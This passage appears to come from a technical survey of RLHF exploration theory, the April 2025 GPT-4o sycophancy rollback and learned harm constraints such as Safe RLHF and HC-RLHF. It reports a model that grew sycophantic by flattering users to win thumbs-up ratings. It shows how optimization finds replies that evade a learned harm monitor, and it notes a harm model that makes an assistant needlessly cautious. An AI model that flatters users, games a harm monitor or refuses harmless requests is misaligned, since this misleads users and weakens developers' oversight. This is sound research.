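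Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true approval, and a larger one often helped considerably. Fresh data can't teach a model a distinction it can't represent. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish "Stop the tablets if you feel dizzy" from the same sentence with "Don't" in front. If people rate the first reply 1.2 and the second 4.4, and rate each equally often, the best score the model can give both is 2.8, however many ratings the developer collects.

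The researchers also ran 500 rounds with a 1-billion-parameter language model, using another model in place of people. On 817 questions, an AI judge preferred the corrected version's answer 440 times and the ordinary version's 256 times, with the rest tied. But this correction used the stand-in model's preferences to choose among candidate replies, which in practice would mean asking people about every candidate. A more practical version, which estimates the error from how much the latest retraining changed the reward model's preferences, had a small advantage, winning 242 to 201.

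### What the theory of online learning guarantees

In the usual loop, people judge whatever the current policy happens to write. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and prove that it can be extremely slow when the KL penalty τ is small. In their example there are only two replies, and the starting policy hardly ever gives the better one. Online DPO, which repeatedly retrains the policy on new comparisons, may fail to find it for

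½ exp( 1/(8τ) )

rounds. That is about 260 rounds for τ = 0.02, 134,000 for τ = 0.01 and 36 billion for τ = 0.005.

Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO objective. A policy trained by DPO implies a utility for each reply:

f̂(y) = τ log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) + constant

XPO adds a term that lowers the probability of replies drawn from the starting policy. That probability shifts to other replies, so the policy in effect treats unfamiliar replies as better until comparisons show otherwise. In each round, XPO compares a reply from the current policy with one from the starting policy.

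After T rounds, the loss of the best policy found is at most of order

(V + R) exp(2R) √( C log|Π| / T )

up to logarithms. R, V and |Π| mean the same as in the bound for χPO. C measures how well the best possible data set could cover all the candidate policies, so the starting policy no longer has to cover them itself. If utilities span 4 units, exp(2R) is about 2,981, and the required number of rounds grows with its square, about 9 million.

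Finding the most optimistic policy can be a very hard computation. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by adding randomness. Their algorithm fits a linear reward function to the comparisons, then draws a random one near it, with more variation where data are scarce. It trains a policy to maximize the random function and asks people to compare the resulting behaviour with the previous policy's. With d features and κ as the smallest slope of the logistic curve, the regret is of order

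√( d³T/κ )

up to logarithms. With ten features and utilities that span 4 units, the average regret falls below 0.5 after about 220,000 rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. A second algorithm reduces the number of questions by collecting behaviour in batches and asking only about the most informative pairs.

Neither method restricts what people see while it learns. XPO moves away from familiar replies, and a random reward function can rank a terrible reply first. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' variant for pure exploration doesn't use its current estimate of quality to choose what to try. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies optimism to robots. Its planner gives extra credit to movements whose outcome or value is uncertain. The regret bound assumes a limited RKHS norm, as SafeOpt's theorem does, but the planner has no safety constraint.

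### Why greedy methods can work

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that the loop can succeed without optimism or extra randomness. Their algorithm optimizes the current reward estimate with a KL penalty, and its regret grows only like log T. The penalty keeps the algorithm from getting stuck like the greedy rule in the thumbs-up example, which stopped trying the better setting. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the probability of each reply stays within a factor of exp(1/τ) of its starting value. With τ = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, so the policy still gives every reply occasionally.

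The regret bound contains the same factor, which is about 22,000 for τ = 0.1 and 485 million for τ = 0.05. The result is therefore compatible with Xie and colleagues' example, in which learning is slow when the penalty is small.

The property that makes greedy learning work also makes the policy keep giving some bad replies. In the earlier example with 10,000 replies, with approval rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and τ = 0.5, the ideal penalized policy still gives one of the ten terrible replies to about one user in 4,700, even with perfect knowledge of f. Wu and colleagues measure regret against this policy, so giving terrible replies at that rate adds no regret.

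Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that a greedy learner's total regret can stay below a fixed limit however long it runs. This regret counts only the reply that the reward model ranks first. It leaves out the replies that are randomly sampled from the policy and shown to the people who supply the comparisons. In the same example, a million conversations would include about 210 terrible replies even after the reward model had identified the best reply.

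Kang's proof also requires every reward function in the learner's class to score one reply to each prompt above all the others by a fixed margin. In a simulation with six possible replies, the top-ranked choice was almost always right well before round 100.

All these regret bounds assume that the learner's class contains the true reward function, the true preferences or the ideal policy. None has a term for misspecification, and Bogunovic and Krause's lower bound for ratings suggests that a persistent error of ε could increase regret by as much as Tε over T rounds. The conservative dueling bandits discussed earlier limit losses during learning, but only relative to a baseline.

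### When the new ratings reward flattery

Asking people again can make the assistant worse if their answers share a bias. Suppose a frozen reward model scores setting 0.5 at 3.9 and setting 0.9 at 3.7, so the developer chooses 0.5. New users then rate 0.9 at 4.2 on average. Retraining on their ratings makes the model's predictions more accurate, but it also leads the developer to switch to 0.9, which the same users would rate 2.5 a week later.

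The GPT-4o update of April 2025, described earlier, is probably the best-known case of user feedback having this effect. OpenAI rolled it out on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

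The longer account that OpenAI published on 2 May explains why its checks didn't stop the release. Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and so did an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their responses with those of other users. But OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a more flattering model will score better both in training and in the test, so the test can't expose the bias.

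The expert testers instead judged whether the model behaved as it should, though some were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite their doubts and later said that decision was wrong.

The episode doesn't show how much damage the thumbs data did on its own, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and neither account reports a test that separates the effects of these changes.

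Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI defends the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But using only thumbs-down data wouldn't remove the bias, since users may also give a thumbs-down to a reply that rightly contradicts them.

OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what people would endorse on reflection, but it takes longer to measure. A developer that waits a week for each measurement can complete at most 52 rounds a year, and users keep receiving the replies in the meantime. Some harms may never show up in long-term satisfaction. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users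 who had taken on false beliefs still gave good ratings.

Experts can catch some of what users miss, but they may disagree with each other. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which psychiatrists rated language models' replies using shared criteria, after calibration, and still agreed poorly.

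## Can a learned model of harm serve as the safety constraint?

SafeOpt-MC used a separate function for safety, which someone had to measure at every trial. The closest equivalent for language models uses two learned models, one that predicts how helpful people would find a reply and one that predicts how harmful they would judge it. The optimizer maximizes predicted helpfulness while keeping predicted harm below a limit. Nobody measures the harm of the replies the optimizer finds, so any error in the harm model is also an error in the constraint.

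### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design. Crowdworkers labelled a reply "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also compared replies to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, because the more helpful reply can also be the more harmful one, as when it gives detailed instructions for a crime. Separating the questions raised the rate at which workers agreed with one another to 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, from 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

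The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model, f̂. The harm model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels together. If ĉ(y) is its score for reply y, the labels enter through

P(a worker labels y harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−ĉ(y))

A reply that scores 2 has an 88% chance of a "harmful" label, and one that scores 0 is on the boundary between harmful and harmless. The labels therefore fix the zero point, which comparisons alone cannot determine, as the "safe" and "unsafe" labels did for the four-legged robot.

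Dai and colleagues first write the constraint as ĉ(y) ≤ 0 for every reply to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limit the average instead:

maximize average f̂ subject to average ĉ ≤ H

where H is the harm limit. The Lagrangian method combines the two scores into one,

f̂(y) − w (ĉ(y) − H)

and adjusts the weight w during training. If recent replies average more than H, w rises; if they average less, it falls. Suppose H = 0, one reply scores 5 for helpfulness and 1 for harm, and another scores 3 and −1. With w = 0.5, the totals are 4.5 and 3.5, so the policy moves towards the more harmful reply. With w = 2, they are 3 and 5, and it moves towards the other one. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme ones improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight.

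The researchers ran the process three times on a language model with 7 billion parameters. Crowdworkers judged new replies in each round, and from the second round on, the researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful ones. On evaluation prompts, crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of the original model's replies as harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. This is good evidence that a learned constraint can work, because people judged the final replies. However, the harm model received fresh human judgments in every round, so the result doesn't show how reliable a frozen one would remain. The harm model's accuracy in predicting the safety labels was 95.6% in the first round and about 85% in the next two, possibly because the new prompts were harder.

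### A test before release

Safe RLHF aims for an average below the limit but doesn't guarantee that the trained policy achieves it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. The developer sets some prompts aside for the test and trains on the rest.
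2. Training maximizes predicted helpfulness under a pessimistic constraint: the average of ĉ, plus K times its standard deviation, must be at most H.
3. The trained policy answers the held-out prompts, and the harm model scores its replies. Student's t-test gives an upper confidence bound on the policy's average score.
4. If this bound is at most H, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

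Step 2 is pessimistic because training adjusts the policy many times on the same prompts, so its average harm on them tends to be lower than on new ones. K depends on the sizes of the training batch and the test set. With 32 replies per batch and 4,000 test prompts, the formula gives a K of about 0.97. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3, the policy has to aim for an average 2.9 below the limit.

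The test itself needs a much smaller margin. With 4,000 replies, a standard deviation of 3 and an allowed failure probability δ of 0.1, the upper bound is 0.06 above the observed average. For H = 0, a policy would therefore pass only if its observed average were below about −0.06.

The theorem states that

P( HC-RLHF returns a policy whose average ĉ exceeds H ) ≤ δ

The proof assumes that the test prompts are independent draws from the prompts users will send, and that the sample average is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples. As printed, the algorithm compares the bound with zero even when H is below zero, so the proof is complete only for H = 0. Subtracting H from each score would fix this.

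### What the guarantee covers

The theorem concerns the harm model's average score. People's judgments enter only through the comparisons used to train the model, and the theorem doesn't account for any difference between ĉ and how people would judge the new replies. If the harm model systematically underrates some kind of dangerous advice, the test will underrate it too.

HC-RLHF also drops the safety labels and trains the harm model on comparisons alone. The harm model's scores therefore have no fixed zero point, so a limit of 0 doesn't correspond to any particular level of harm.

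HC-RLHF's safety guarantee doesn't cover replies written during training. The policy may produce any number of harmful replies before the final test. This isn't a problem if the harm model only scores them, but it is if they go to users. In this respect HC-RLHF resembles constrained Bayesian optimization more than safe Bayesian optimization.

Because this constraint limits only the average, it allows a few terrible replies after release. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter constraint, stochastic dominance. At every level of harm, the share of replies above that level must be no larger than under a reference policy. Many mild replies then cannot offset a terrible one, but if the harm scores are wrong, the comparison with the reference policy can be wrong too.

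δ applies to a single run of the procedure. If a developer trains ten policies that are all slightly above the limit and tests each on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes can reach 65%.

Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times with δ = 0.1 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Every policy passed the test, so the refusal in step 4 was never needed, and none exceeded the limit on a larger held-out set. Thirty successes are just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. The same harm model supplied the scores for training, testing and this final check, so the experiment supports the statistical guarantee but does not test the harm model's accuracy.

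In a comparison at five harm limits, with one run each, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. A GPT-4 model also rated the two methods' replies to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's reply less harmful 46% of the time and more harmful 29% of the time, with the rest tied. No people took part in the evaluation.

A developer could make the test measure human judgments of harm by having people label the replies to the held-out prompts. The proof needs independent, unbiased measurements, and human labels can provide them. If people flagged 2.45% of the test replies as harmful, as they did for Safe RLHF's final model, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 1,800 labels would be enough to conclude with 90% confidence that they would flag fewer than 5% overall. That is less than half the number of replies the harm model scored in the HC-RLHF test. The labels would still miss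 any harm that people don't recognize.

### How the optimizer finds underestimated harm

Maximizing a reward model selects for replies whose quality it overestimates. Adding a learned harm constraint also selects for replies whose harm is underestimated, because a harmful reply can pass only if the harm model rates it as less harmful than it is. Optimization pushes toward such replies whenever breaking the rule would make a reply more helpful.

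Suppose 10% of an assistant's replies to a prompt are harmful, with a true harm of +2, and the rest have a true harm of −2. The harmful replies are more detailed, so people find all of them more helpful than any safe one. The reward model predicts helpfulness perfectly. The harm model's errors are random and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a limit of 0, the harm model classifies 97.7% of replies correctly.

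The assistant writes n replies, discards those with a predicted harm above 0, and shows the user the most helpful of the rest. If none are left, it refuses to answer. If any harmful reply gets past the filter, the assistant shows the user a harmful one.

| Replies per prompt, n | Chance that the user gets a harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 90% |

At n = 1,000, the replies users see have an average predicted harm of about −0.5 but an average true harm of about +1.6. HC-RLHF's test would pass this policy because its predicted scores are well below the limit on new prompts too. Testing on held-out prompts protects against a policy that looks good only on its training prompts, but the harm model makes the same errors on both sets.

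Lowering the limit to −1 reduces the chance of a harmful reply to 13% at n = 1,000, but the chance rises back to 74% at n = 10,000. A fixed margin guarantees safety only if it is larger than the harm model's largest error, and 97.7% accuracy on typical replies doesn't show that it is.

The example is unfavourable because every harmful reply is more helpful than every safe one. If harm and helpfulness were unrelated, only about 0.3% of the replies that pass the filter would be harmful, and picking the most helpful reply that passes wouldn't make harm more likely. But developers constrain harm largely because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

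### Errors in trained harm models

The errors in the example are random, but a real harm model's errors can follow a pattern that a policy could learn. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, report that Safe RLHF's harm model reacts to alarming words more than to meaning. A novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the reply was that this is impossible without a lockpick, so the character should call a locksmith or wait. The harm model classified this reply as unsafe. They also found that harmful replies without alarming words can pass undetected. A policy trained against this model could therefore reduce its harm score by changing its vocabulary.

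They trace another error to the comparisons. Someone has to rank even two harmless replies, which raises the harm score of the slightly worse one. Five replies to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and move a harmless reply above zero, where it counts as harmful. This error makes the assistant needlessly cautious but not dangerous.

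Pandit and colleagues instead train a classifier on labels alone, and it agrees with human safety judgments about 92% of the time. They also replace the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty that applies only when average harm exceeds the limit. If rewards span 10 points and the penalty weight is at least 100, the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most 0.1. "Certifiable" in the title refers to this bound, which again concerns the average score from a learned model. The 92% agreement rate is also lower than the accuracy in the example above, though how much this matters depends on how the errors are distributed.

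Other methods apply the harm model at a different stage or do without it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a 2026 paper, leaves the language model unchanged and trades helpfulness against harm as the model generates each reply. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) train the policy directly on preferences and safety labels, without separate reward and harm models. They argue that errors in such models carry over into the policy and build up over long control tasks. The policy can still be wrong about behaviour that people never labelled, because it has to generalize from the behaviour they did label.

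### Learning the constraint from feedback

The learner can also ask people about the constraint as it searches. In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) study problems in which the objective is known and only the constraint depends on human judgment. Their example is a manufacturer who wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95% of customers like. The manufacturer can calculate the calories from the recipe but has to ask customers whether they like the cookie.

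Their algorithm, ACOL, concentrates on options that might still be the answer. It ignores an option once it knows whether the option meets the constraint, or once it has found a permitted option with a higher reward. It stops when no uncertain options remain. In the worst case, the number of trials is of order

d / m²

up to logarithms, where d is the number of features and m is the distance from the constraint's limit to the option closest to it. With ten features and m = 0.1 this is 1,000, and with m = 0.01 it is 100,000. ACOL may try options that violate the constraint, and only its final recommendation has to be safe.

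ACOL avoids measuring every option directly by assuming that the constraint is a linear function of known features and that feedback is right on average. The linear assumption fails when features interact. Suppose the harm is −1 for advice to take only drug A, only drug B, or neither. A linear model then predicts −1 for advice to take both, even if the combination is dangerous.

In a driving simulator, the versions of the algorithm with a guarantee needed about 100,000 answers, while those with a hand-picked β needed about 1,000 and still found the right controller. Constraints also had an advantage over penalties in the simulator. When other vehicles blocked the road, a controller with a fixed penalty for getting too close tried to drive through them to keep up its speed, while one with a constraint stopped. The penalty would have needed a new weight for each situation.

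*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) doesn't require linearity. An evaluator watches segments of a simulated robot's behaviour and labels a segment "unsafe" if it contains even one unsafe moment. The learner then classifies a type of moment as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. If the evaluator never makes a mistake, an unsafe moment can't occur in a segment labelled safe. The learner can then err only by classifying a safe moment as unsafe. Any policy that meets the limit on inferred harm therefore also meets it on true harm.

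This guarantee depends on an evaluator who never misses an unsafe moment and on feedback that covers every situation. Occasional mistakes may do little damage, since the learner follows the majority. But in the earlier drug interaction example, 86% of raters would label the dangerous reply safe, so the learner would too.

Chirra and colleagues replaced human evaluators with a script that knew the true costs. In most tasks, the learned constraint worked nearly as well as the true one. In the least successful of the reported zero-tolerance tasks, the robot violated the constraint in 1.9% of steps, compared with 0.4% for the best run of a method that knew the costs. The robot learned by trial and error, so it could behave unsafely during training.

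### When part of the constraint is unobservable

A developer may want each new reply to be nearly as good for the user as the current assistant's would have been. The user sees only one of the two replies, so nobody learns how the other would have turned out. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* replaces the missing outcome with a cautious estimate.

The method trains a predictor on past results of the current policy, then checks its errors on a separate calibration set. Suppose the calibration set contains 99 conversations, and the predictor's largest underestimate of a rating is 0.9. If the next conversation comes from the same population, its rating has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the prediction by more than 0.9. When the predicted rating for the current assistant is 3.6, the method therefore uses 4.5 as an upper bound. If the developer accepts a loss of up to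 half a point, a new reply needs a rating of at least 4.0 to count as safe.

SAFE-BOCP controls how often new replies fail this test. To keep the total rate of violations below 5%, the developer sets the target at about 4%, which leaves room for the 1% chance that the estimate is too low. With four such estimates in one constraint, the target falls to about 1%. In tests on film ratings and a simulated chemical reaction, violations stayed below the allowed rate, and most of the violations the method counted were false alarms. When the estimates are very uncertain, the method often keeps the current policy.

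What the current assistant would have achieved on a new case isn't observed, so estimating it requires assuming exchangeability, meaning that the new cases are like the calibration cases, or that the developer knows how to reweight the calibration cases to match. A change in who uses the assistant can break this assumption. The optimizer can't easily break it by itself, because its choice of new reply doesn't affect what the current assistant would have achieved. The new reply's own outcome is observed.

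The paper suggests the same technique would work for any constraint with an estimated part. It would be much less reliable for a learned model of the new reply's harm, because the optimizer chooses which replies to submit to that model. In the example with 1,000 replies per prompt, calibration on random replies would show that true harm is at most 2 points above the prediction for 97.7% of them, but this would be true for only about 10% of the replies the optimizer selects.
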